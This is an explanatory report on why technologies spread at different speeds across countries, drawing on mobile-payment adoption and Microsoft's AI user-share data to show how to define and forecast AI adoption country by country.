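# Why the same technology spreads at different speeds in different countries, and how to forecast AI adoption country by country

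## What differs between countries when a technology spreads, and why payments are a useful test

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. Economists have studied it formally since the 1950s and have repeatedly found that countries with access to the same technology adopt it years apart and then use it to very different degrees. Anyone forecasting how widely people in one country will use artificial intelligence (AI) a few years from now has to ask why these differences arise, and can draw on a long record of earlier technologies.

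Paying by phone is one of the clearest cases in that record. In 2017, 37.6% of Kenyan adults owned a debit card, according to World Bank data in the payments-industry magazine *Transaction Trends*. Roughly three-quarters of Kenyans had a mobile money account, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Holders of bank accounts on rise* (2018). These accounts are tied to a phone and let people send money by text message without dealing with a bank. In the United States, cards were more common than phone payments. Card ownership was far higher than in Kenya or China, but only 24.6% of adults paid by phone, according to an estimate used in *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging* (Han and Wang, 2026). China was more like Kenya, with more than 60% of adults paying by phone.

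These figures measure slightly different things. The Kenyan figure covers everyone with a mobile money account, while the American figure covers people who hold a phone to a terminal or scan a code in a shop. Other surveys also give different percentages, though the countries still rank in the same order. The Federal Reserve's survey for 2017 found 28.7% for the United States, and the World Bank found that half of account owners in China used a phone to make a transaction from their account, which implies less than 60% of all adults. By 2025, 21.3% of American consumers made mobile payments in shops, more than double the share in 2021, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City data in EMARKETER's *Pay by bank could gain in-store traction through tap to pay*. That is lower than the estimate for 2017, almost certainly because it counts a narrower set of payments.

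Access does not explain the ranking. The first recorded phone payment dates from 1997, when Coca-Cola installed a vending machine in Helsinki that took orders by text message. Around the same time, the oil company Mobil began letting drivers pay for fuel with a radio tag. Kenya's M-Pesa started only in 2007. Google and Apple launched their phone wallets in 2011 and 2014, so Americans had plenty of time to try one before the 2017 surveys.

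Across 94 countries, Han and Wang find that income per head explains about four-fifths of the variation in debit card ownership but essentially none of the variation in phone payments, at least in a simple linear regression.

### The path of a technology within a country

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The economist Zvi Griliches traced this pattern in 1957 for hybrid corn in American states, and later researchers found it for many other products. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of the 2026 report by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, attributes the slow start to caution, as people wait to see how the first users fare. Once enough people have adopted the technology, falling prices, better infrastructure or a change of policy can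 set off rapid growth. The curve flattens when most of the remaining non-users cannot adopt the technology or do not want to, and even very successful technologies rarely reach everybody.

The usual formula for this curve is the logistic:

*Y(t) = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))*

*Y(t)* is the share of possible users who have joined by time *t*, and *c* is the ceiling, the share of the population that will eventually use the technology. The number *b* sets the speed, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth peaks when half the eventual users have joined, at *t = −a/b*.

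Two countries can therefore differ in when the steep part of the curve comes, how steep it is, and where the curve levels off. Early on, a forecaster cannot tell a late start from a low ceiling. While few people have joined, *Y* is close to *c·e^(a + bt)*, so halving the ceiling has the same effect on the data as delaying the start by *(ln 2)/b* years. If *b* is 0.5, that delay is about 1.4 years. A country heading for 40% then looks just like a country heading for 80% that started about 1.4 years later, and their curves diverge only when growth in the first country begins to slow.

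The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. For phone payments in Kenya, it was about ten years, from the Helsinki vending machine to M-Pesa. Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived. China recorded 276.8 billion mobile payments in 2017, about 200 per person. Another country could have the same share of users but a tenth as many payments per person.

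Kenya is also an example of a ceiling. Nearly 70% of adults had taken up mobile payments within four years of M-Pesa's launch, and six years after that the share had risen only to about three-quarters.

The S-curve has limits as a forecasting tool. Researchers fit it after the fact, and it does not explain why growth begins or where it will stop. Some technologies spread in several waves, as improved versions replace earlier ones. The curve also describes the share of a population that uses a technology, and it often fails when the data measure how much the technology is used.

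### Why people wait

A better technology can spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with its quality. People usually already use something else for the same purpose, which is called the incumbent technology. For most Kenyans in 2007 that was cash, and for most Americans in 2014 it was cash and cards. An incumbent firm is an established company that earns its income from the incumbent technology, such as a bank that issues cards or a network that charges a fee on each card purchase. Han and Wang attribute the slow American uptake of mobile payments to cards, because card users gain little by switching, but they concede that their model does not explain how far ahead Kenya and China were.

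Whether someone adopts a technology also depends on other people's choices. A payment app is useless if only one person has it, and each relative, landlord or shopkeeper who joins makes it more valuable to everyone already on it. Economists call this a network effect.

Payments in shops add a complication because they form a two-sided market, one that needs two groups at once, in this case shoppers and merchants. Merchants will not pay for equipment that no customer uses, and customers will not set up an app that no shop accepts. This is a coordination problem, in which many of them might gain if they all switched at the same time, but nobody gains by switching alone.

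In several countries, fewer than 10% of adults paid by phone in 2017, even though paying by phone was far more common in countries with similar incomes. Han and Wang suspect coordination problems in these countries. That is reasonable, but low uptake cannot confirm it, because an expensive or unreliable service would also keep uptake low.

### Two centuries of lags and gaps

Much of the modern evidence on adoption lags goes back to Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They found that countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, on average. They used the shape of each technology's later growth to estimate when it arrived, because many countries kept no record of their first tractor or telephone.

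Their method rests on a regularity. On a logarithmic scale, use of a technology grows fast after it arrives and then settles towards a steady trend. With the effects of income and of nationwide shocks set aside, the curve has roughly this form:

*log(use) = A + g·t + k·ln(t − τ − D)*

Here *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so *t − τ − D* is the number of years since the technology arrived. The growth rate at time *t* is *g + k/(t − τ − D)*, and the second term shrinks over time.

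Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reached one country in 1910 and another in 1940, and a researcher has data for both from around 1950. The extra growth is *k*/40 and hardly changing in the first country, but *k*/10 and falling quickly in the second. A sharp bend in the curve therefore suggests that the technology arrived recently, and the researcher picks the value of *D* that best reproduces the bend.

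The constant *A* reflects intensity. Long after the technology arrives, the bend has faded and the curves of different countries run parallel. The vertical distance between two curves then measures how much more one country uses the technology than the other, after allowing for income. This distance depends on both the number of users and how much each of them uses the technology, so an estimate of intensity from this method is not a ceiling.

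In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri applied an extended version to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They took the common shape of each technology's curve mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, then fitted the other countries to it. The average lag was 42 years. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 1.1% shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8% shorter in Western ones, so lags converged. Intensity averaged 47% of the Western level, and this gap was wider for newer technologies than for older ones. They calculate that the two trends together can generate about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

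How far such numbers can be trusted depends largely on whether the curve bends the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested this by letting the curvature vary, and in 94% of cases they could not reject a common shape, which is reassuring. But they also discarded 35% of their estimates as imprecise or impossible, so the averages describe only the cases in which the method worked. The impossible estimates arose mostly because the data began after the bend had passed.

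*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, the working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo behind the WIPO chapter, updates the exercise. It adds mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, and average intensity in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones. Only 57% of the estimates passed the tests for plausibility and precision. The table shows a selection, with the logarithmic intensity figures converted into percentages.

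| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

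The 53% is probably too high for developing economies. It appears to be an average over all 1,275 usable pairs of country and technology, 347 of which belong to the advanced economies that serve as the benchmark. When Fink and colleagues separate the two groups in a regression, the figure for developing economies is 44%.

The last row of the table needs even more care. Among technologies from before 1990, Fink and colleagues find the same widening gap in use as Comin and Mestieri did. For the three later ones, 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, the gap closes or reverses. They take this as evidence of leapfrogging, in which poorer countries overtake richer ones by skipping a technology that the richer ones adopted. Yet their data for these networks measure access rather than use, because they count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For computers, cellphones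 and the internet, where the data count machines or users, average intensity is still half the advanced level or less. A forecaster who used 4G as the precedent for AI would therefore confuse being able to open a chatbot with regularly using one.

The lags depend on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives it an average lag of 37 years. A later starting date would shorten that considerably. Differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, compared with 28% for differences between countries.

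The lag has almost vanished for generative AI. WIPO notes that people in nearly every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, because it ran on internet connections and devices they already had. Forecasters still have to explain intensity and the ceiling, and the historical record is much less encouraging on intensity than on lags.

### What payments add

Two centuries of data show that countries differ in how much they use a technology, but little about why. Comin and Mestieri explicitly leave that question open, and their measure of intensity combines the effects of everything from bad roads to hostile interest groups. Finding the causes requires cases in which the technology stays much the same while something else varies.

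Payments come close to that. A phone that sends text messages or scans QR codes works the same way in Nairobi, Shanghai and Chicago. Handsets were not the main obstacle, since the low-income countries in Han and Wang's sample already had, on average, about 66 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2012. But the services that companies built on those phones differed. M-Pesa customers deposit and withdraw cash at shops and petrol stations, many of which already sold airtime for the phone company Safaricom, while Apple Pay works through a bank card. Comparisons are cleaner between countries that built the same kind of system, especially a fast payment system, which moves money between accounts at different providers within seconds at any hour.

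Payments also leave unusually good records. Central banks and payment companies count transactions, and the World Bank interviewed more than 150,000 adults in 144 economies for its 2017 survey. Researchers can therefore often measure the share of people who use a service separately from how much those people use it, whereas the long-run estimates of intensity combine the two.

Rules and market structure vary a great deal between countries. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, reached most adults within about a year, while Mexico's CoDi, which had a similar purpose, stalled. In China, Alipay and WeChat Pay carried an estimated 92% of mobile payment volume as of October 2017, according to CGAP's *2017 Global Findex*. A forecaster hopes to learn from such differences, but countries always differ in several ways at once. Kenya had many city workers who sent money home to villages, and China's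 technology firms used payments data to sell loans. Either fact might explain part of what looks like the effect of a rule or a lack of payment cards.

The main limit of comparing AI with payments is that a payment needs a recipient on a system that can receive it. A student can ask a chatbot to explain a theorem even if nobody else uses it. Network effects and coordination problems may therefore be much weaker for many uses of AI. If so, a forecaster who relied on cases where payment systems spread slowly would be too pessimistic about AI, and one who relied on the fast cases would give too much credit to whoever solved the coordination problem.

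To forecast adoption in one country, a forecaster first decides what counts as use. The next steps are to find out what people there already use for the same purposes, who would have to switch together, and who can order or block the change. The forecaster then checks each cause that mattered for payments separately against evidence on AI before including it. Only after that does the forecaster make a starting estimate from past cases, adjust it for the country, and give a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. The forecast also matters for safety, because part of the risk from AI in any country depends on how much people there use it and on the rules and defences around that use.

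## Decide what counts as adoption before forecasting it

"AI adoption in South Korea" can mean the share of Koreans who have opened a chatbot, the share who use one at work, the share of companies that use AI, or the number of people who pay for it. These figures differ greatly, and countries can rank differently on each. A forecaster has to pick one, find out who publishes it, and understand how the publisher measures it.

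Six quantities commonly go by the name of adoption:

- Any use by individuals is the share of people who used an AI tool at least once in some period.
- Use at work is the share of employed people who use AI for their jobs.
- Use by firms is the share of companies that use AI for anything at all.
- Use in production is the share of companies that use AI to make the goods or services they sell, and not just to draft job adverts.
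- Depth of use is how much each user does with AI.
- Paid use is the number or share of people who pay for an AI product.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 15% of the world's working-age people used AI. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which about 78% of organisations used AI in 2024. Both figures can be right, because a company with 10,000 employees counts as a user even if only one department uses AI.

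### The Microsoft series

The broadest set of country figures, covering 147 economies, comes from Microsoft, where Misra and colleagues work. For its AI user share, Microsoft estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It released the second-quarter 2026 figures on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The share was 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 64.3% in Singapore. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%.

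News reports give different second-quarter figures for the UAE. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives 70.1% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Emirati newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), and the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์, in a report of 28 September 2026, give 73.3%. Microsoft's own first-quarter figure was 70.1% (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026), so the Chinese site almost certainly repeated the old number. The latest figure for Japan in the table below comes from the same Chinese article, but the article's numbers for South Korea, the United States and the world match the other reports.

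| AI user share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
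| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The columns cover periods of different lengths, which makes growth easy to misread. The world figure rose by about a third of a point per month between the second and third columns and again between the third and fourth, up from a fifth of a point per month during 2025. The total increase was smaller the second time, 1.0 point rather than 1.5, because the midpoints of the periods were about three months apart rather than four and a half.

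The user share in the United States rose by 1.7 points in a quarter, or almost 0.6 points a month, which is a little slower than the previous pace and much faster than in 2025. MediaPost's headline described the country as stalling, but that fits only its rank, which stayed at 21st.

Microsoft also stresses that the gap between the richer North and the poorer South is widening. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, but the ratio barely changed, with the North's share going from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. In the latest quarter the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7% for the North. Relative growth is often the better guide early on, because the start of an S-curve is close to exponential. If two regions followed identical curves a few years apart, the gap in percentage points would also widen for a while.

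An apparent ceiling in this series may not last. Misra and colleagues plotted user share against income per head, found that it levelled off between 25% and 40% in rich countries, and suggested that this might be a ceiling under current conditions. Five economies were above 40% at the time. A year later there were twelve, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%.

### How Microsoft turns device data into a national figure

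Microsoft bases its measure of AI use on telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, rather than on asking people whether they use AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes Microsoft as drawing on more than a billion Windows devices. Misra and colleagues describe the steps for turning this data into a national figure.

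1. Microsoft takes the people in a country whose devices share diagnostic data and drops anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, since they may do most of their computing elsewhere. It then works out what share of the rest visited an AI service.
2. In countries where fewer people than average share their data, Microsoft blends the observed share with the world average. If *γ* is the country's observed share, *γ̄* the world average, *α* the proportion of users who share data and *ᾱ* the world average of that proportion, the blended share is *γ(α/ᾱ) + γ̄(1 − α/ᾱ)*. The fewer people share data, the closer the result moves to the world average.
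3. Next comes an adjustment for people without a computer. Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market for PCs and tablets, which gives an estimate of all such devices, and divides that by the working-age population. It then converts this ratio, *r*, into a scaling factor, *0.9 × (r − r_min)/(r_90 − r_min) + 0.1*, where *r_min* is the lowest ratio of any country and *r_90* is the 90th percentile. Multiplying the share of Windows users by this factor gives the share of the population that uses AI on a computer.
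4. To add phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop figure by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, as estimated by the analytics firm StatCounter. Where that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average.
5. Some people use AI on both kinds of device. Microsoft assumes that the two habits are statistically independent, multiplies the desktop share by the mobile share to estimate the overlap, and subtracts the result from the sum.

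A hypothetical example shows how much these corrections matter. Suppose 40% of a country's observed Windows users visit an AI service, against a world average of 20%, and people there share data at half the average rate. Blending the country's figure with the world average lowers it to 30%. Multiplying that by a scaling factor of 0.55 puts desktop AI users at 16.5% of the working-age population. If mobile and desktop traffic are equal, Microsoft adds 16.5 percentage points for phone users, subtracts 2.7 for people counted twice, and publishes a figure of 30.3%.

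If people in this country had shared data at the average rate, the same behaviour would have produced 39.2%. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the blended data would imply a true share of 16.5%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is probably larger than they assume and expect a slight overestimate. In a country where the same people use both devices, the overestimate could be much larger.

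These adjustments affect some countries more than others. Misra and colleagues write that the vast majority of users in parts of Europe decline to share data, but they do not name the countries. If use in one of these countries is above the world average, blending lowers its figure. Misra and colleagues note that Denmark falls below the trend for its income, and they suggest public sentiment, education, workplaces and regulation as possible reasons. If few Danes share their data, the blending method would be another possible reason.

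The scaling factor cannot fall below 0.1, so the country with the fewest computers counts as if a tenth of its people had one, even if the real proportion is 3%. In countries where most people go online by phone, Microsoft also has to infer the behaviour of phone users from the minority who own a computer. Kenya is far ahead in phone payments, yet its AI user share is only 8.7%. That figure may be correct, but this method is poorly suited to measuring AI use on phones.

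The method multiplies by device ownership, which also rises with income. This creates part of the strong correlation that Misra and colleagues report between user share and income per head (a rank correlation of 0.83). The correlation is therefore not independent evidence that AI spreads like payment cards, which also follow income closely.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) counts as a user anyone who visited one of 19 tracked services at least once during the period. Someone who tried ChatGPT once therefore counts the same as someone who works with it all day. The tracked services include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, but not Doubao or Kimi, two popular Chinese chatbots.

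These problems make comparisons between countries less reliable than trends within one. Misra and colleagues point out that the scaling for phones does not affect the underlying desktop trend. An error that stays constant from one quarter to the next also largely drops out of a growth rate. South Korea's rise from 25.9% to 40.6% is therefore good evidence of rapid growth, but a two-point difference between Denmark and Finland is too small to show which country has higher adoption.

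### Where the series is weakest

Microsoft has limited telemetry for Russia, Iran and parts of China. China's user share was 16.3% in the second half of 2025 and 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest rise of any economy in the table, while twelve of the fifteen economies where the share grew fastest were in Asia. Adoption in China may have stalled, but it is at least as likely that Chinese users were on devices or services that Microsoft does not track.

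Much of Africa has no national estimate. If a country has too little traffic or fewer than two million people, Microsoft pools it with its neighbours and gives the whole group the same figure. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger, Mali and eight other West African countries all have 10.1% for the first quarter of 2026, so a forecast for Nigeria that relies on this series is a forecast for the region. Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five others all have 7.6%. Of the 46 African economies in the table, 29 have figures that match their neighbours' in every period.

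Measuring AI use as a share of people online, rather than of the working-age population, narrows the gap between the Global South and the Global North from 12 percentage points to about 7. In the first quarter of 2026, about 66% of people in the South and 90% in the North had internet access, so roughly 23% of people online in the South and 31% in the North used AI. The estimates are imprecise because the internet figures are not limited to people of working age. Much of the gap between the regions thus comes from unequal internet access, and a forecaster who expects a country's access to grow quickly should look at both measures.

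### Asking people and firms

Telemetry, such as a log of visits to a chatbot, doesn't show whether the user was preparing a sales pitch or doing homework, so any figure for use at work has to come from asking workers. Employees may hide use that their employer forbids, and people who use AI features inside other software may not think of them as AI. Survey results also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. That figure covers one product, counts anyone who had ever tried it, and includes people over 65, only 6% of whom had used it. It doesn't measure how many people used AI at work last week. Misra and colleagues also note that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States.

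Official surveys of firms use more careful sampling, but their results are still hard to compare. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. The US Census Bureau includes smaller firms, which tend to use less new technology. It first asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and later widened the question to any business function. The wider question can only raise the share of firms that answer yes, so a series that spans the change will jump even if no firm does anything new. The OECD compiles national surveys like these, so such differences affect its comparisons too.

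An unweighted count of firms also ignores their size. If the ten largest employers in a country adopt AI, the share of firms using it hardly changes, but the share of workers using it could rise considerably.

### Depth and payment

Microsoft writes that "intensity of use" increased in the first quarter of 2026 because 26 economies now had a user share above 30%. User share measures how many people use AI, not how much they use it.

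Depth of use can grow far faster than the number of users, so tracking only the number of users can miss most of the change. On GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, the number of merged pull requests (accepted changes to shared code) involving AI coding agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the worldwide user share rose by less than a fifth, from 15.1% to 17.8%.

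Depth is harder to compare between countries. Microsoft reports that developers in Japan uploaded code changes 129% more often in early 2026 than a year before, compared with 78% more often worldwide. Japan was only 48th by user share. But uploads include code that people wrote without AI, and one developer with several agents can produce many of them. OpenAI's report on the capability overhang, its term for the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, gives a more direct measure. It compares countries by how much people use the more advanced features of OpenAI's products. This measure covers only OpenAI's customers, and the company has a commercial interest in persuading governments that their citizens should use its products more.

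Counting paying users is useful because people seldom keep paying for a product they never open. But the count also depends on prices, incomes and access to credit cards, and it misses people who use free products. It would therefore be of little use to a forecaster in China or Russia, where Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's free chatbot had 89% and 43% of the market, respectively.

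### South Korea and the United States change places

In the first half of 2025, 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 25.9% of South Koreans. Half a year later, South Korea led by 30.7% to 28.3%. By the second quarter of 2026, its lead had grown to 7.6 percentage points.

The order reverses if we count the people who use AI. The United States has about 220 million people of working age and South Korea about 36 million. Multiplying by the shares who used AI in the second half of 2025 gives roughly 62 million American users and 11 million Korean ones.

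Microsoft describes the United States as the largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions, with South Korea second, but it ranks countries by total subscriptions. The American working-age population is about six times as large as South Korea's. If the United States had four times as many subscribers, South Koreans would still be about 50% more likely to subscribe. Microsoft does not give the number of subscribers, so we cannot tell from the ranking which country has more paid use per person. The ranking also covers only one company's product.

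An electricity planner needs the number of AI users and the depth of use, whereas someone studying how AI changes schools or elections in South Korea probably needs the share of people who use it. Neither would learn much from hearing that one country is "ahead".

Which country is growing fastest depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting share. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's user share rose by 3.5 percentage points and Japan's by 2.2. But Japan grew slightly faster relative to its starting share, by 9.8% compared with South Korea's 9.4%.

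### Writing a question that can be resolved

Two people could both make good forecasts for "Will most South Koreans use AI by the end of 2027?" and never agree on who was right, because the question doesn't define what counts as using AI. The following rules prevent most of these disputes.

1. Define the user, the population and the period. Microsoft's January 2026 report calls the 16.3% for late 2025 a share of the world's population, while its May 2026 report calls the same figure a share of the working-age population. A question also has to say whether one visit is enough. Registering for a service is weaker still, as the difference between registered and active users of Mexico's CoDi shows.
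2. Name the publisher and the document that will decide the answer. If a question had asked whether the UAE would exceed 72% in the second quarter of 2026, a judge relying on the Chinese report would have answered no, and a judge relying on the Thai report would have answered yes.
3. Ask about a level where possible. A rank depends on what other countries do, and the American rank stayed the same while American use grew. Changes can also suffer from rounding: Microsoft gives the UAE's rise in the second half of 2025 as 4.6 points in one place and 4.5 in another, in the same report. If the question has to be about growth, it should specify percentage points or per cent. The Chinese headline describes the latest worldwide rise as 1%, when it was one percentage point, or 5.6%.
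4. Allow for the delay in publication. Microsoft released its figures for April to June 2026 on 21 September, so a question about the last quarter of a year cannot close on 31 December.
5. Decide in advance what happens if the method changes. Microsoft says it is still refining how it measures adoption, and adding a popular service to its list could raise a country's figure overnight. The question can use the first published figure, name a substitute source, or become void.
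6. Check that the source really measures the country. Whether Nigeria will overtake Ghana is a pointless question while Microsoft assigns both the same regional figure, and a question about China needs a source with better coverage.
7. Where the forecast will inform a decision, add a second question about depth, work or payment. Once most people in a country have tried AI, the user share has little room left to rise, and most of the later growth will be in how much they use it.

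A better version of the South Korean question would be "What will South Korea's AI user share be for the second quarter of 2027, in per cent to one decimal place, as first published by Microsoft? The question is void if Microsoft has not published a figure by 31 December 2027, or if it announces a change, effective after the second quarter of 2026, to the age range, the definition of a user or the list of tracked services."

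## Examine what people already use: how cards slowed phone payments

After choosing what to measure, a forecaster finds out what people in the country already use for the same purpose. People switch to a new technology only if it is better than what they already have by enough to justify the expense and effort of switching. Otherwise they keep using what they have, which economists call lock-in.

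Han and Wang built a model of payment choice based on the difference between people who paid in cash when phone payments arrived and people who already had cards. The model is simple enough to work through on a pocket calculator, so it is fairly easy to see which of its conclusions are robust and which depend on uncertain numbers.

### Two kinds of phone payment

Card-substituting systems, such as Kenya's M-Pesa, work without cards or bank accounts. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, calls such services mobile money, a term that excludes services that only give customers phone access to an ordinary bank account. In 2018, 45.6% of the world's mobile money users were in sub-Saharan Africa and 33.2% in South Asia.

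Card-complementing systems, such as Apple Pay, let customers pay by phone with a card they already have, and the money moves through the same banks and card networks. Toh (2026), in *Are U.S. Consumers Ready to Use Pay-by-Bank...*, found that cards funded 88% of phone payments in US shops in 2025. American phone payments can therefore grow for years without taking business from cards, and a forecaster who waited for card use to fall would miss that growth.

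### The pattern across countries

Han and Wang combined World Bank survey data on mobile money accounts in 76 countries with a market-research firm's estimates of phone payments in shops in 23 countries. Five countries appear in both sets, so the combined data cover 94 countries, which together account for 91.4% of world GDP. All the figures are for 2017 or close to it.

Debit card ownership rises with income per head across these countries. Phone payments seem unrelated to income across the full set, but Han and Wang find a pattern when they exclude the 35 countries where fewer than 10% of adults paid by phone. Among the other 59, phone payment becomes more common as income rises towards $2,500 a head, less common between $2,500 and $25,000, and more common again above that. A smoothed curve through the data peaks at $1,918 and reaches its low point at $30,317. Most poor and middle-income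 countries have card-substituting systems, and most rich ones have card-complementing systems.

### When switching repays its cost

In the model, cash arrives first, then cards, then phone payments. Each has a running cost, a percentage of the user's spending that covers things like handling, safekeeping and fraud. Cards and phone payments also have a one-off joining cost, which includes opening an account, getting equipment and learning to use it. The joining cost is the same for everyone, but the saving on running costs grows with spending, so richer people join first.

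The rule for joining follows from comparing two plans, joining now and joining a year from now. Let *I* be a person's yearly income, all of which the person spends, and let *k* be the joining cost. Joining now saves *(τ_old − τ_new)·I* over the coming year, where the two *τ* terms are the running costs of the old and new methods. But it also means paying *k* a year sooner. People in the model value a dollar next year at *β* = 0.95 of a dollar today, so paying early costs them *(1 − β)k*, or 5% of the joining cost. Joining now is worthwhile if

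*I ≥ (1 − β)k / (τ_old − τ_new)*

Han and Wang rely on a 2012 European Central Bank paper by Schmiedel, Kostova and Ruttenberg for the running costs of cash (2.3%) and debit cards (1.4%). They had no such figure for phone payments, so they estimated it together with the joining costs, by searching for the values that best reproduced six features of the 2017 data, including average adoption and the incomes at the peak and the low point. They estimated the phone's running cost at 1.395%, just below that of cards.

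| Switch | Joining cost | Saving per $1,000 spent | Income at which switching pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to card | $590 | $9.00 | $3,277 |
| Cash to phone (card-substituting) | $176 | $9.05 | $971 |
| Card to phone (card-substituting) | $176 | $0.05 | $175,760 |
| Card to phone (card-complementing) | $78 | $0.05 | $78,170 |

The second and third rows describe the same service at the same price. The minimum income at which it becomes worthwhile is less than $1,000 for a cash user but more than $175,000 for a card holder, because the card has already removed nearly all the cost that the phone could save. The phone wallet is cheaper to join but still not worthwhile for most card holders. A card holder who spends $50,000 a year would save $2.50 a year with it, which is less than 5% of its joining cost ($3.91).

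### Adoption in a poor, a middle-income and a rich country

To turn these thresholds into national figures, Han and Wang assume that incomes follow an exponential distribution. The share of people earning more than *x* is then *e^(−x/λ)*, where *λ* is the country's average income. They also assume that incomes grow by 2% a year and that phone payments arrive unexpectedly, so nobody has delayed getting a card to wait for them. When phone payments arrive, everyone who earned more than $3,277 the year before therefore already has a card. After a year of growth, these people earn more than $3,342.

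If both kinds of phone payment are available, the share of people who use one in the first year is

*F = e^(−971/λ) − e^(−3,342/λ) + e^(−78,170/λ)*

The first two terms give the share of people with incomes between $971 and $3,342, who have no card and spend enough to benefit from a phone account. The last term is the share of people who have a card and are rich enough to add a phone wallet.

With an average income of $2,000, the first term is *e^(−0.486)*, or 61.5%, and the second is *e^(−1.671)*, or 18.8%. The third is practically zero, so 42.7% of people pay by phone. The same calculation for two richer countries gives the rest of this table.

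| Average income | Already had a card | Move from cash to phone | Add a phone to a card | Total paying by phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 19% | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| $15,000 | 80% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| $60,000 | 95% | 4% | 27% | 31% |

The poorest of the three countries has the most phone users, although people in all three face identical costs and follow the same rule. This is called leapfrogging, and it happens because most people in the poorest country still used cash when phone payments arrived, so they had much more to gain than card holders elsewhere. The middle-income country has the fewest phone users because four-fifths of its people have cards and hardly any of them are rich enough for a phone wallet to be worth the cost. In the richest country, over a quarter of people are rich enough.

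Which product can succeed in a country also depends on the country's place on the curve. When Han and Wang remove the card-substituting option from the model, phone payments collapse in most poor and middle-income countries, because a wallet that needs a card is useless to people without one. Removing the card-complementing option lowers adoption somewhat in rich countries and changes little elsewhere.

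### A small improvement can end lock-in

The result changes completely if the phone's running cost falls slightly. For the three lower values Han and Wang try, the formula gives the following shares of people paying by phone.

| Running cost of phone payments | Saving for a card holder per $1,000 spent | Average income $2,000 | Average income $15,000 | Average income $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
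| 1.395% | $0.05 | 43% | 14% | 31% |
| 1.37% | $0.30 | 44% | 56% | 84% |
| 1.34% | $0.60 | 48% | 79% | 94% |
| 1.3% | $1.00 | 60% | 91% | 98% |

A fall from 1.395% to 1.3% makes almost no difference to cash users, but it multiplies card holders' saving by 20. This lowers the income at which a phone wallet becomes worthwhile for them from $78,170 to $3,909. Adoption in the richest country then rises from 31% to 98%, and the poorest of the three countries drops from first place to last. Once the saving reaches about $1.17 per $1,000, even the poorest card holder switches immediately.

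Han and Wang state more generally that leapfrogging happens only if some people who have the older technology would gain too little from the new one to switch. If the new technology is good enough for all of them to switch immediately, the countries that led with the old technology also lead with the new one.

Lock-in therefore holds only while the new technology is slightly better than the old one, which is probably the most useful result here for a forecaster. Slow uptake among people who already have a good technology is evidence that the current version of the new one isn't worth the switch. It is much weaker evidence about the next version, so a forecaster who extended the slow trend could be badly wrong within a few years. When a technology is improving quickly, how close it is to being worth the switch matters more than how many people have switched.

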